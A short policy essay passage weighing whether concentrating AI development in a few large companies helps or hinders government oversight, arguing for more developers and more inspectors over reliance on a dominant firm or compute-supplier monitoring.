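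Large developers are also harder to control. A government that depends on one company's model for defence and tax collection will hesitate to switch it off, however good its inspectors are. Safety researchers with only three possible employers may be slower to criticise any of them. Competitors can find each other's mistakes, as OpenAI and Anthropic tried to do in 2025. A fault also does more damage in a model that everyone uses than in one of twenty competing models.

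Defenders of concentration can answer that competition causes much of the danger, because a company with many close rivals has less time for testing. This is a serious argument for limiting the pace of development, but a weaker one for limiting the number of developers, since two companies can race as recklessly as ten. Concentration may not keep monitoring simple for long either, because better algorithms let smaller developers reach the leaders' earlier capabilities.

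Governments could instead monitor the suppliers of chips and cloud computing, who are few and serve developers of every size. This would keep the market for models open, but it would give regulators a reason to tolerate concentration among the suppliers. Accepting more developers and paying for more inspectors is safer, because a government can train several hundred inspectors in a few years but may never be able to break up a dominant company, as the American search case against Google suggests.
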